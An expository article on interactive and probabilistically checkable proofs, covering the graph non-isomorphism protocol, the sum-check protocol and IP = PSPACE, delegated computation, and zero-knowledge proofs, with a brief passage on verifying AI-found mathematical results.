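# Interactive and probabilistically checkable proofs: being convinced without understanding why

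## Provers, verifiers and what it takes to be convinced

An interactive proof is a conversation in which one party, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that a mathematical claim is true. The prover may have unlimited computing power, and it may lie. The verifier has little computing power, but it can toss coins, ask questions that depend on the tosses, and check the answers. The theory of interactive proofs dates from 1985 and belongs to computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. Its basic finding is that a weak verifier can become almost certain of claims it could not have settled alone, without learning why they are true.

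### Written proofs and four classes of problem

Suppose a university has to fit 400 exams into 30 time slots so that no student has two exams at once. Finding such a timetable may take an enormous search, but a finished one is easy to check by going through the students and looking for a clash. The timetable is a witness, a piece of data that shows a claim to be true once someone checks it. As with an ordinary written proof, anyone can check it at any time without meeting the person who found it.

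Let x be the claim (here, the list of exams and enrolments and the assertion that 30 slots suffice). A witness is a string w, not much longer than x, that passes a fixed and fast test R(x, w). If the claim is false, no string passes. "Fast" means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x, such as its square or cube. Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by criteria like these, and four of the classes matter here.

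- P contains the problems that a computer can settle in polynomial time, such as whether a road map offers a route of under 100 kilometres between two towns.
- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a witness that a computer can check in polynomial time, such as whether a timetable without clashes exists.
- coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have such a witness, such as whether every possible timetable has a clash, which a single good timetable would refute.
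- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the player to move in a board game can force a win within as many moves as the board has squares.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, and all three lie inside PSPACE. Most researchers believe the four classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

Nobody knows how to give short written proofs for every problem in coNP. A valid timetable proves that one exists. A single fact is sometimes enough to prove that none exists, for instance that one student has enrolled for 31 exams, more than there are slots. But no known kind of short proof works for every impossible timetable, and there are too many candidates to check them all.

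### Coins, questions and a small error

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) described NP as covering the proofs that can be "written down in a book" and proposed to study those that can be "explained in class". Explaining a proof in class is easier than writing it down, because the writer must answer every possible question in advance. Babai and Moran (1988) thought mathematicians had always known this at some level. They saw a proof as "a process of convincing a distrustful party" and believed formal logic had left that party out.

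Interaction alone adds nothing, however. If the verifier picks its questions by a fixed rule, the prover can work them all out beforehand and write down the whole conversation, which then serves as an ordinary witness. The verifier therefore has to toss coins, so that the prover cannot prepare. It must also accept a small chance of being fooled. If no sequence of coin tosses could lead it to accept a false claim, a single accepted conversation, written out with its tosses, would prove the claim to anybody and so would also be a witness. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson note in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that without coins, or without any error on false claims, interactive proofs are no more powerful than NP.

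The exact definition has two conditions. Let V be a verifier that tosses coins and runs in polynomial time, and let P be the honest prover.

- Completeness: if the claim x is true, V accepts after talking to P with probability at least c.
- Soundness: if x is false, then for every prover P*, whatever its strategy and computing power, V accepts with probability at most s.

The number s is the soundness error, the highest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim. Babai and Moran set c at 2/3 and s at 1/3, while the 1985 definition requires far smaller errors, but the choice hardly matters because repetition shrinks the errors. If the honest prover never fails (c = 1), the verifier runs the conversation k times with fresh coins and accepts only if every run succeeds, which reduces the soundness error to s^k. If the honest prover sometimes fails, the verifier accepts if most runs succeed.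 With c = 2/3 and s = 1/3, a standard bound shows that the chance of a wrong majority is at most e^(−k/18), so 250 runs bring it below one in a million.

Completeness concerns one cooperative prover, whereas soundness covers every possible prover. The verifier therefore doesn't have to assume anything about the prover's honesty or inner workings. It has to trust only its own coin tosses, as Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) stress in the journal version of their paper. However, rejection is much less informative than acceptance, because the claim may be false or the prover may be incompetent.

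### An example: two graphs that are not the same

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. The relabelling is an obvious witness to isomorphism. Non-isomorphism means that no relabelling works, and a graph of 1,000 points has more than 10^2567 possible relabellings. *Computer scientist claims to have solved the graph isomorphism problem* (2015) reported László Babai's announcement that year of a much faster algorithm for comparing graphs, though its guaranteed running time still grows faster than any polynomial. When Goldreich and his co-authors took up the problem in the 1980s, nobody knew a short written proof of non-isomorphism that would work for every pair, but they found an interactive proof that takes only a few lines to state.

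Both parties have the two graphs, G₀ and G₁, in front of them. One round goes as follows.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, H, to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph H came from.
4. The verifier compares the answer with its coin. One wrong answer and it rejects.

For example, let G₀ be six points joined in a ring and G₁ six points joined in two separate triangles. Both have six lines, with two at every point, so these counts do not tell them apart. Suppose the coin picks G₁ and, after shuffling the point numbers, the verifier sends the lines 1–4, 4–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–5 and 5–2. The prover sees that 1, 4 and 6 form a triangle and answers "G₁". Shuffling the ring can produce 60 different lists of lines and shuffling the triangles can produce 10. No list appears in both groups,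 so the list always determines which graph the verifier started from, and a prover that can recognise isomorphic graphs will get every round right.

Now suppose the claim is false, and G₁ is the same ring as G₀ with its labels permuted. Shuffling either graph gives the same 60 lists, each with the same probability, so any H the prover receives is equally likely to have come from G₀ or G₁. H therefore contains no information about the coin flip, and even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. A lying prover passes one round with probability 1/2, ten rounds with probability 1 in 1,024 and twenty rounds with probability 1 in 1,048,576. Goldreich and colleagues have the verifier send all its shuffled graphs in one message, as many as the graph has lines. The coin flips are independent, so the calculation stays the same, and for a graph with 1,000 lines the soundness error is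 2^(−1000).

"One in a million" here is the chance that a false claim would pass. The chance that a claim is false once it has passed also depends on what the verifier believed beforehand. After twenty correct answers, a verifier that started out 99 per cent sure that the graphs were isomorphic should still give about a one in 10,000 chance that they are. Ten more rounds are enough to push that chance below one in ten million.

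By the end, the verifier is practically certain that the two graphs differ, but it cannot name any way in which they do. It holds twenty graphs that it shuffled itself and twenty answers that match its own coin tosses, so every bit the prover sent was one it already knew. The prover never mentioned that one graph is in a single piece and the other in two, and for large graphs the verifier might not be able to find such a difference in a lifetime.

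### Two inventions in the same year

Two papers presented the idea at the same conference. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff came to it from cryptography. Their work began with the puzzle of how to play poker securely over the telephone, and reviewers rejected the paper repeatedly, according to a16z crypto's *How Zero-Knowledge Proofs Were Invented*, a summary of an interview with Goldwasser. They wanted to measure how much a proof reveals beyond the truth of the theorem. In the extreme case, zero knowledge, it reveals nothing else. Their first example, about numbers that are not perfect squares in clock arithmetic, already made the prover guess coin flips. The verifier flips a coin to decide whether to send a random square or a random square multiplied by the number in question, and the prover has to say which one it received.

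Babai's *Trading Group Theory for Randomness* (1985) had a more modest aim: to find the smallest extension of NP that would include certain problems about groups of matrices that nobody could place in NP. His prover is Merlin, whom he later described in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* as "infinitely intelligent but never trusted", and his verifier is King Arthur, who is reasonable but impatient. The technical difference is that Merlin sees Arthur's coins. That would ruin the graph protocol, since the prover could read off the answer. But Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that any interactive proof with hidden coins has a counterpart with open ones that needs at most two extra messages, so secrecy adds no power. Neither group knew in 1985 that the method covers the whole of PSPACE, which others showed some years later.

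### Three things a convinced verifier may lack

Goldwasser and her colleagues give the example of a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. The usual way to prove that such a tour exists is to show the tour itself, called the witness, but this reveals far more than the fact that it exists. An interactive proof can establish that fact without revealing the tour. In *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, Blum (1986) applied this idea to mathematical theorems. A mathematician could leave colleagues highly convinced that a theorem is true without giving them any help in writing down its proof.

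A witness can show that a claim holds without explaining why. The finished timetable shows that 30 slots are enough, but not why 30 are enough when 29 may not be. In contrast, if one graph is in a single piece and the other is in two, that fact is both quick to check and the reason the graphs differ.

The third is the means to convince someone else. If the verifier of the graph protocol shows a colleague its twenty graphs and twenty correct answers, the colleague should not be convinced. The verifier could have produced the same record alone, by tossing coins, shuffling graphs and filling in its own tosses as the prover's replies, even if the two graphs were isomorphic. The answers were evidence because the prover gave them without seeing the coins, and only the verifier knows that the coins were hidden. Babai and Moran noted early that third parties would find the outcome hard to accept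 because the verifier has to toss the coins, and that later generations cannot recheck the proof as they can one in a book. A sceptical colleague can question the prover afresh, but only while the prover is available.

These three can be missing in different combinations. Babai and Moran discuss a 300-digit number that has passed 1,000 independent runs of a randomised primality test. Each run would expose a composite number more than half the time, so the chance of a composite passing them all is below 2^(−1000), smaller than the chance that cosmic rays have flipped the critical bits in the computer. The test gives no witness and no insight into why the number is prime, but others can easily be convinced, because anyone can rerun it with their own coin flips. Babai and Moran thought that conviction without understanding could be better founded than conviction based on a written proof. They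 considered it "certainly much safer" to declare such a number prime than to assert the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof then ran to more than 5,000 pages scattered over a century of journals.

### Results that only a machine can find

Mathematicians have begun to take the verifier's role. On 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979, an algebraic counterpart of the question of whether P equals NP. The proofs leave the original question open, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out. Anthropic's paper runs to 70 pages and names an internal Claude model as its author. The company also published a version in Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*,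 its documentation states that "No human mathematician has checked the proof."

That is still a written proof, and anyone with a computer can run the check again, but its readers may lack an explanation of why the result is true. If AI systems come to find results that no human could have found, this gap between checking and understanding will become wider and more common. The interview with Goldwasser discusses the proposal that such systems should have to prove their answers. But a soundness bound requires a claim precise enough to be true or false, and a verifier able to test the prover's replies. Claims about graphs and prime numbers meet both requirements. It is much less clear that claims such as "this is the best plan available" or "this drug is safe" can meet them. How far verification alone can justify trust in superhuman results depends on whether claims like these can meet both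 requirements.

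## Checking a claim too large to examine: the sum-check protocol

The graph protocol depends on a trick with shuffled labels. Nobody knows a similar trick for the impossible timetable, where the prover has to rule out every arrangement of the exams. Until the end of 1989, most theorists, including Babai by his own account, doubted that conversation could help with claims of that kind.

It took a month to prove them wrong. On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan emailed a few friends a protocol that needed several provers, none of whom could hear what the others told the verifier. On 13 December Nisan, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and Howard Karloff circulated a version with a single prover. On 26 December Adi Shamir announced that he had extended it to all of PSPACE. Babai suspects that more than a dozen people were racing to take that last step. All of this work relies on the sum-check protocol, which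 lets a verifier check a sum over exponentially many cases by computing just one.

*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) applied the idea to the permanent of a matrix. This number can count, for example, the ways to pair off N boys with N girls when only some pairs are acceptable. Babai and Fortnow, and also Shamir, then adapted the idea to logical formulas, where it is easier to follow.

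### Turning a formula into a polynomial

A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables using "and", "or" and "not". The timetable problem can be written as a formula with 12,000 variables, one for each pair of an exam and a slot. A variable is true when that exam is in that slot. The formula is true when each exam has exactly one slot and no student has a clash. Every assignment of true and false that satisfies it is therefore a workable timetable, and "no timetable exists" means "this formula has 0 satisfying assignments". There are 2^12,000 assignments to consider.

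Arithmetisation replaces the logic with arithmetic. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and translate as follows:

- "not a" becomes 1 − a
- "a and b" becomes ab
- "a or b" becomes a + b − ab

Take the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or x₃). The first bracket becomes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and the second becomes 1 − x₂ + x₂x₃, so the whole formula becomes the polynomial

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₂ + x₂x₃).

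When each variable is 0 or 1, f equals 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false, so adding up f over all eight assignments counts the satisfying ones. There are four, because if x₂ = 0, x₁ must be 1 and x₃ can be either value, and if x₂ = 1, x₃ must be 1 and x₁ can be either value.

The translation also gives f values at points with no logical meaning, such as x₁ = 5, x₂ = 7, x₃ = 3, and the verifier will test the prover at points like these. The verifier needs the formula to evaluate f there, so the method fails for a black box that answers only yes-or-no questions. To keep the numbers small, both parties calculate in a finite field. The simplest kind is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by p. Modulo 101, for example, 115 becomes 14.

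### The protocol, round by round

The prover claims that the sum of f over every assignment of zeros and ones to its m variables equals K. The verifier uses the formula to find an upper bound on the degree of f in each variable (the highest power of that variable that occurs).

1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(X) in one variable. It should be what remains of f when X stands in for x₁ and the prover sums over all zeros and ones for the other variables. The verifier checks the degree and checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = K. Then it picks a random field element r₁ and sends it to the prover.
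2. In round i the first i − 1 variables are fixed at the random values picked so far. The prover sends gᵢ(X), with X in place of xᵢ and the later variables summed over. The verifier checks the degree, checks that gᵢ(0) + gᵢ(1) equals gᵢ₋₁(rᵢ₋₁), and picks rᵢ.
3. After round m every variable has a random value. The verifier works out f(r₁, …, rₘ) itself and accepts if the result equals gₘ(rₘ).

Each round replaces two cases, 0 and 1, with one random value, so the number of cases never grows. Unlike in the graph protocol, the verifier can reveal its random values, but it must not reveal rᵢ until the prover has sent gᵢ.

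In the example, which uses arithmetic modulo 101, an honest prover claims that the sum is 4 and sends g₁(X) = 2X + 1. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 1 + 3 = 4 and picks r₁ = 5, where g₁ equals 11. The prover sends g₂(X) = (5 − 4X)(2 − X), and the verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 10 + 1 = 11. It picks r₂ = 7, where g₂ equals 115, or 14 modulo 101. The prover sends g₃(X) = 37 + 41X, and g₃(0) + g₃(1) = 37 + 78 is also 115. The verifier picks r₃ = 3, where g₃ equals 160, or 59 modulo 101. It then evaluates the original polynomial at 5, 7 and 3 and gets (−23) × 15 = −345, which is also 59 modulo 101, so it accepts.

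Now let the prover claim that there are five satisfying assignments. It can't send 2X + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 4. Suppose it sends 3X + 1 instead, which passes the check, and keeps adjusting its later polynomials so that they pass too. With the same random values the two conversations compare like this:

| Round | Random value | Honest polynomial | Its value there | False polynomial | Its value there |
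|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2X + 1 | 11 | 3X + 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 7 | 4X² − 13X + 10 | 14 | 4X² − 8X + 10 | 49 |
| 3 | 3 | 41X + 37 | 59 | 76X + 37 | 63 |

All three false polynomials pass their checks, but the verifier computes the final value itself and gets 59, not the 63 the prover is committed to, so it rejects. The prover would have escaped if the verifier had happened to pick r₁ = 0, where 3X + 1 and 2X + 1 both equal 1. The false claim would then have become a true one, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on.

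### Why a false count rarely survives

Two different polynomials in one variable over a field F, both of degree at most d, agree at no more than d points, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d and so has at most d roots. If F is finite, they therefore agree at a random element of F with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in F.

The error bound follows by tracking the lie. Suppose the claim entering a round is false. The honest polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the true number, and the prover's polynomial has to match a different number, so the two polynomials differ. At the random point they disagree except with probability d/|F|, and if they disagree, the claim entering the next round is false as well. A prover that never gets lucky arrives at the last step with a false claim about a single value of f, which the verifier computes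 for itself. With m rounds, the chance of at least one stroke of luck is at most

m · d / |F|.

In the example m is 3 and no variable has degree above 2, so the bound is 6/101, or about 6 per cent. Counting the degrees separately (1 for x₁, 2 for x₂ and 1 for x₃) lowers it to 4/101. The verifier must check the degree because otherwise the prover could send a polynomial that differs from the correct one only at X = 1, and a random value would almost never reveal the difference.

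A larger field makes the error negligible. For a formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses, the degree in each variable is at most 300. The prime p should be larger than 2^100 anyway, because otherwise a false count could equal the true one modulo p. With such a prime, the soundness error is below 3 in 10^26. The verifier reads 100 polynomials with at most 301 coefficients each, about 30,000 numbers, instead of trying more than 10^30 assignments.

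A "no" answer means the count is 0, so the protocol gives an interactive proof for every problem in coNP. The prover can show that no 30-slot timetable exists, whatever the reason. If 30 is the minimum, the prover can show that too, by producing a 30-slot timetable and proving that the number of 29-slot timetables is 0. Lund and his colleagues also covered every problem with a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every", because a theorem of Seinosuke Toda shows that counting is at least as hard as any of these problems.

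### Moves and countermoves: IP = PSPACE

Claims about games can alternate between "there is" and "for every" any number of times. "White can force a win" means that there is a White move such that for every Black reply there is a White move, and so on to the end of the game. Every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, can be translated into this form, with a formula preceded by one quantifier ("there is" or "for every") for each variable. Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that the claims a polynomial-time verifier can check with coin flips and interaction are exactly those in this class.

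The quantifiers translate as "and" and "or" did. "For every x" becomes the product of the polynomial's values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "there is an x" becomes a + b − ab, where a and b are those two values. The earlier formula becomes a small game if White chooses x₁, then Black chooses x₂, then White chooses x₃, and White wins when the formula is true. White can force a win by setting x₁ = 1 and then setting x₃ equal to x₂.

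Translated directly, however, the quantifiers push up the degree. Write A for x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Applying "there is an x₃" to f gives

A + A(1 − x₂) − A²(1 − x₂),

which has degree 3 in x₂, up from 2, and degree 2 in x₁, up from 1. Each quantifier can double the degree in the variables that remain, so a hundred of them can push it past 10^30. The verifier couldn't read such a polynomial, and the error bound would be worthless.

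The remedy is that 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Only the values at 0 and 1 matter to the truth of the claim, so the parties may replace any polynomial h by

(1 − x) · h(0) + x · h(1),

where 0 and 1 go in for the variable x and the other variables stay as they are. The new polynomial agrees with h at x = 0 and x = 1 and has degree 1 in x. Doing this for x₁ and x₂ reduces the expression above to x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, or "x₁ or x₂", which describes exactly the positions that White can still win. "For every x₂" then leaves x₁, and "there is an x₁" leaves 1. The claim is true.

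The verifier can't trust the prover to have made the replacement correctly, so each replacement gets its own round. Suppose the current claim is that the reduced polynomial has the value v at x = r. The prover sends a polynomial g(X), which it claims is the unreduced polynomial with the other variables fixed at their current random values. The verifier checks that (1 − r) · g(0) + r · g(1) = v, draws a new random value s for x, and continues with the claim that the unreduced polynomial equals g(s) at x = s. If the old claim was false and the prover passes the check, the new claim is also false, except at a few unlucky values of s, for the same reason as before.

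Alexander Shen contributed this way of reducing degrees. Shamir's own solution repeatedly renamed the variables, replacing each with a fresh copy before it passed through more than two "for every" quantifiers. For n variables, Shen's version takes n rounds for the quantifiers and n(n + 1)/2 for the reductions, which is about half a million rounds for 1,000 variables. If the original polynomial has degree at most 10,000 in each of these variables and the field has about 2^61 elements, adding up the degrees as before gives a soundness error below one in 200 billion.

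Generalised chess shows how the verifier can be convinced that a claim is true without learning why. Suppose the prover claims that White can force mate within n² moves from a given position on an n-by-n board. (Without the limit, a game might last exponentially long and the claim might fall outside PSPACE.) The prover and the verifier encode the moves as bits, turn the rules into a formula and run the protocol. By the end the verifier is practically certain that White wins. It holds a list of random field values and some polynomials whose coefficients combine the outcomes of an enormous number of games, but even White's first move does not appear among them. The verifier could play the whole game by asking the prover, at each turn, to name a move and prove that the new position is also won, but without that help it plays no better than before.

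The ordinary way to test White's claim would be to play Black, but that test is only as good as the person playing. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, describe Shamir's theorem as the result that a verifier asking random questions can settle the same problems as a contest against a clever opponent. The verifier doesn't have to find Black's best defence, because a false claim about the game becomes a false claim about polynomials, and different polynomials disagree almost everywhere.

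PSPACE is also the upper limit on what a single prover can prove to a polynomial-time verifier, because a computer with polynomial memory can work out how well the best possible prover would do against a given verifier. It explores the tree of possible conversations one branch at a time, averaging where the verifier tosses coins and taking the maximum where the prover chooses its answer.

### What the honest prover has to compute

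So far the prover's computing power has been assumed to be unlimited. Soundness needs that assumption, but it is a serious drawback for completeness. In the first round for a formula with 100 variables, each value of g₁ is a sum of 2^99 terms. A machine that added 10^18 terms a second would need about 20,000 years to compute one such value. Faster ways of counting are known for many formulas, but no known method avoids exponential time on all of them.

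Knowing the answer doesn't help the prover. Suppose an AI system discovers by an ingenious argument that no 30-slot timetable exists. It still can't reply to the verifier's first random value unless it can compute the sum the protocol then asks for. If its argument is short enough, it can write it down and have it checked like any other proof. If not, the sum-check protocol will convince the verifier only if the system can also count solutions, which seems harder than deciding whether one exists. In 1990 Babai listed as an open question whether a less powerful prover could prove such "no" answers.

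*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) points out that the honest provers in the earlier protocols take more than polynomial time even on easy computations, because those protocols turn the entire computation into one big algebraic expression. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum had presented an alternative in 2008 under the subtitle "Interactive Proofs for Muggles", and the 2017 paper is the full version. Muggles are people without magic in J.K. Rowling's novels, and the subtitle contrasts the honest prover in this protocol with Babai's, who was called Merlin.

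### Checking a computation layer by layer

Their protocol is doubly efficient, meaning that the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work than running the computation would take. Its typical use is to let a small device hand a long calculation to a remote server it doesn't trust. Soundness holds even if the server has unlimited computing power.

The computation can be written as a circuit in layers. The input enters at the bottom, each gate adds or multiplies the values of two gates in the layer below, and the output leaves at the top. The circuit's size S is the number of gates, and its depth d is the number of layers. The verifier must check the output without evaluating all S gates.

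A verifier that checks only one random path down from the output can easily miss a false claim. At each gate, it asks the prover for the values of the two gates that feed it, checks the arithmetic, and picks one of the two at random to check next. If the output is false, at least one of the two values is false, but it may be only one. The verifier then picks the false value with probability 1/2 at each layer, so it follows false values all the way to the bottom with probability 2^(−d). Checking both values every time would catch the error, but the number of claims would double at each layer.

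Goldwasser and her co-authors avoid both problems by spreading the values of each layer over a polynomial. They label the gates in layer i with points of a small grid, and Vᵢ is the unique polynomial of low degree that takes the gates' values at those points. It also has values everywhere else, and a change at a single gate changes Vᵢ at most points. The layers are tied together by the equation

Vᵢ₋₁(z) = Σ β(z, p) · [ add(p, a, b) · (Vᵢ(a) + Vᵢ(b)) + mult(p, a, b) · Vᵢ(a) · Vᵢ(b) ],

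where the sum runs over all gates p in the upper layer and all pairs a, b in the lower one. The wiring polynomial add(p, a, b) is 1 if gate p adds gates a and b and 0 if it doesn't, and mult does the same for multiplication. The factor β(z, p) is the weight that gate p's value has at the point z. The right-hand side is a sum of a low-degree polynomial over a very large number of cases, so the sum-check protocol applies. Going down by one layer takes three steps.

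1. The verifier holds one claim about the upper layer, that Vᵢ₋₁ has a certain value at a certain point. It runs the sum-check protocol with the prover on the right-hand side.
2. To finish, it needs the values of Vᵢ at two random points a and b. It can't compute them, because that would mean evaluating the circuit, so the prover supplies both.
3. The verifier merges the two claims into one. It draws the line through a and b, and the prover sends the polynomial that Vᵢ becomes along this line. The verifier checks that the polynomial has the two claimed values at a and b, then picks a random point on the line. The value there is the single claim that goes on to the next layer.

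If either of the two claims is false, the prover's polynomial for the line is also wrong, and it almost always gives the wrong value at a random point. Lund and colleagues had already used this technique in 1989 to reduce claims about the permanents of two matrices to a claim about the permanent of one matrix. At the bottom layer, the verifier no longer needs the prover, because V is built from the input, which the verifier already has.

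The total soundness error is at most 7mdδ/|F|, where m is the number of coordinates in a gate's label and δ bounds the degree of the wiring polynomials in each variable. A field with at least 700mdδ elements keeps the error at or below 1 per cent, and repeating the protocol lowers it further. The prover runs in time polynomial in S. The verifier's running time is roughly the input length times a polynomial in d and log S.

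Suppose a circuit has 2^40 gates, about a trillion, arranged in 1,000 layers. A grid with four coordinates, each taking 1,024 values, is large enough. Each layer then takes 12 rounds of sum-check, so the whole conversation takes about 12,000 rounds. If the wiring polynomials have the lowest degree possible, the prover sends fewer than 30 million numbers in total.

That figure leaves out the work of evaluating the wiring polynomials. For a circuit with no pattern, the verifier would have to read the entire wiring, which is as much work as running the computation. Most circuits of interest follow a pattern that a short program can generate. If that program needs very little memory, the prover can evaluate the wiring polynomials too and prove those values by the same method. For an irregular circuit, the verifier can evaluate the wiring polynomials before it knows the input and keep a short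 summary. It can use each summary only once, because reusing it would compromise soundness.

The saving also depends on the computation's depth, because the verifier's work grows with it. The protocol saves the most when many operations can run in parallel, and nothing when each step has to wait for the one before. It doesn't help with the chess example either. Goldwasser and colleagues note that if both parties run in polynomial time, the problem must be solvable in polynomial time, because anyone could solve it by running both parts. Without being handed a witness, a polynomial-time prover can prove only the results of computations it can carry out.

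Later work addressed these limits. Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler built the first working system for delegating computations, using a protocol based on this one. Guy Rothblum, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson let the verifier read only a small part of the input, but the verifier is then convinced only that the claim holds for some input close to the real one. *Constant-round interactive proofs for delegating computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) reduced the number of rounds to a constant for polynomial-time computations that use limited memory. Yael Kalai, Ran Raz and Ron Rothblum covered every polynomial-time computation, however deep, with one message in each direction. However, their scheme is an argument that relies on a cryptographic assumption, so a prover with enough computing power to break the cryptography could get a false result accepted.

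## Zero-knowledge proofs

The sum-check protocol convinces the verifier, but it also reveals information the verifier didn't ask for. In the worked example, the prover's first polynomial was 2X + 1, which equals 1 at X = 0 and 3 at X = 1. From this the verifier learns that three of the four satisfying assignments set x₁ to true. In a large timetable problem, such figures would give a rival a head start in finding a timetable. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier without giving this kind of help.

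### What it means to learn nothing

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined learning nothing by comparing the verifier's view of a conversation with what it could have produced alone. The view consists of the verifier's own coin tosses and the messages it receives. A proof is zero-knowledge if for every polynomial-time verifier V* there is a simulator, an efficient algorithm that is given only the claim x and, whenever x is true, produces views that match those from V*'s real conversations with the prover. Anything V* could compute after a conversation, it could also compute after running the simulator, so it gains only the assurance that x is true from the prover.

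The match can be more or less exact.

- In perfect zero knowledge, simulated and real views have exactly the same probabilities.
- In statistical zero knowledge, the probabilities differ by a negligible amount, which shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power as the length n of the claim grows. Even an observer with unlimited computing power would hardly ever notice.
- In computational zero knowledge, the probabilities may differ a lot, but no polynomial-time test can tell the two kinds of view apart with more than a negligible advantage.

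The definition covers every V* because a verifier may cheat to learn more. In the graph protocol, an honest verifier learns nothing because it already knows every answer. But a dishonest one could send a graph it found elsewhere and suspects is a relabelled copy of G₀ or G₁, and the prover's answer would tell it which. Aaronson (2011) notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that this simple protocol is zero-knowledge only if the verifier follows the rules, and that Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson designed a more elaborate one that withstands cheating. In their version, the verifier must first show that it knows how to turn one of the two graphs into the graph it sent, which means it already knows the answer.

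### The three-colouring protocol

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson also found a zero-knowledge proof for a problem in NP that seems much harder. The prover claims that the points of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. The prover could prove this by showing the colouring, but the verifier would then learn the whole solution.

The protocol relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The prover commits to a value by sending a message that hides it, and can later open the commitment so that the verifier can check that the value is the original one. A commitment must be hiding, so that the verifier can't read the value early, and binding, so that the prover can't change it afterwards.

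1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, for example by turning red into blue, blue into green and green into red throughout its colouring. It then commits to the new colour of each point separately.
2. The verifier picks an edge at random.
3. The prover opens the commitments for the two points at its ends.
4. The verifier rejects unless it sees two different colours from the agreed three.

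If no valid colouring exists, then whatever the prover commits to, at least one edge has a bad pair of colours. In a graph with 100 edges, the verifier picks such an edge with probability at least 1/100, so a cheating prover passes one round with probability at most 0.99. It passes 2,000 rounds with probability at most 0.99^2000, or about 2 in a billion.

Because the prover shuffles the colours afresh each round, the verifier sees only a random pair of different colours and can't combine what it sees in different rounds. Without the shuffling, the verifier would see every edge after about 500 rounds on average and could write down the whole colouring.

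The simulator guesses which edge the verifier will pick, commits to two different random colours at the ends of that edge, and commits to red everywhere else. If the verifier picks that edge, the simulator opens the commitments at its ends and records the round. Otherwise it returns the verifier to its state at the start of the round and tries again with a new guess. With 100 edges, this takes about 100 attempts per round. The result looks like a successful conversation, although nobody involved had a colouring. A real prover can't cheat this way because it can't reset the verifier after seeing which edge it picked.

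The commitments are the part of the proof that uses cryptography. In one standard construction, both parties use a function f that is easy to compute, hard to invert, and never gives the same output for two different inputs. To commit to a bit b, the prover picks two random strings of bits, r and s, and sends f(r), s, and the sum of b and r·s modulo 2, where r·s counts the places in which both strings have a 1. To open the commitment, it reveals r. Since f(r) fits only one r, even a prover with unlimited computing power can't change b. Goldreich and Leonid Levin showed that anyone who could guess from f(r) and s whether r·s is odd, noticeably more often than by chance, could also invert f.

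Soundness in this version needs no assumption, but the zero knowledge is computational, because secrecy lasts only as long as f is hard to invert. If the prover instead uses commitments that hide the value perfectly, secrecy no longer depends on that assumption. But each commitment must then be consistent with every possible value, so a prover with enough computing power could open it to any of them, and the proof becomes an argument. No commitment scheme can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding. Perfectly hiding commitments may be better for a claim whose witness has to stay secret for fifty years, since a verifier can keep the messages and try to break the cryptography later, while a cheating prover has to break it during the conversation.

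Blum's protocol for round trips through a network needs fewer rounds than opening one edge at a time. The prover relabels the network at random and commits, for each pair of points, to whether a link joins them. The verifier then tosses a coin. On heads the prover opens every commitment and shows the relabelling, and on tails it opens only the links that make up the tour. A prover without a tour can prepare for one outcome but not both, so 29 rounds reduce its chance of cheating successfully to the same 2 in a billion.

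### From colouring to every proof

The exam timetable is a colouring problem. The exams are the points, an edge joins any two exams that share a student, and the 30 slots are the colours. A university could run the protocol with 30 colours and convince its students that a timetable exists without publishing any part of it.

Because three-colouring is NP-complete, a fast procedure can turn any other claim in NP into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the claim is true. The same procedure turns a witness for the claim into a colouring. A prover that holds a witness therefore needs only polynomial time, unlike the honest prover in the sum-check protocol.

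One claim of this kind is "theorem T has a proof of at most n symbols in set theory". The proof is the witness, and checking it line by line is fast. Aaronson points out that every mathematical statement with a conventional proof therefore has a zero-knowledge proof of comparable size. The verifier learns that a proof within the length limit exists, but nothing about the ideas in it.

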